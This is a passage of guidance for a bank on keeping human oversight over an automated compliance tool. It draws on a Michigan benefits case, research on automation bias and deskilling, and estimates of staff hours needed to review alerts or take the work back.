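Time records are still useful evidence of what happened. In the Michigan lawsuit, an agency witness said that in their opinion an examiner had decided one woman's case. But the log showed that the case had moved through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., with the label "batch", which the system used for automatic steps. A bank can look for similar patterns, such as 30 approvals in a minute.

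**Written reasons for agreeing.** A consultant to the Michigan agency proposed requiring a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed with the system's recommendation, but not when the examiner agreed. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that such a rule discourages corrections. Requiring a short written reason for either choice removes the imbalance. At two minutes each, the reasons would add about 33 hours of work a month for the bank's 975 reviewed files.

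The evidence for asking reviewers to write down their reasons is mostly indirect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but the students were not writing reasons or reviewing compliance files. Reviewers may also paste the same reason each time or let a language model write it. It is better to ask them to name one fact from the original records that supports the decision and does not appear in the tool's summary.

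**Authority to stop the tool.** No experiment appears to have compared compliance teams that can stop a tool with teams that cannot, so the evidence comes from cases such as Michigan's. Named people on every shift should have this authority, and managers should not penalise someone who had good reason to stop the tool but turned out to be wrong. The bank can run an unannounced drill to check that the duty officer can stop automatic closures without phoning the vendor to find out how.

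**The bank needs enough skilled staff to take the work back.** Switching off the tool would add about 2,256 hours of review a month to the 244 that people already do, which is the work of about 17 people. Few banks will keep 17 people in reserve. But if 2,000 of the alerts cover the most serious risks, four trained people could review those while the rest wait or go through the old rules. The bank should decide in advance which alerts come first, and tell its supervisor if the delay could affect required reports.

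Reserve staff also need practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Still, it supports having reserve staff work regularly without the tool, as investigators also need to do.
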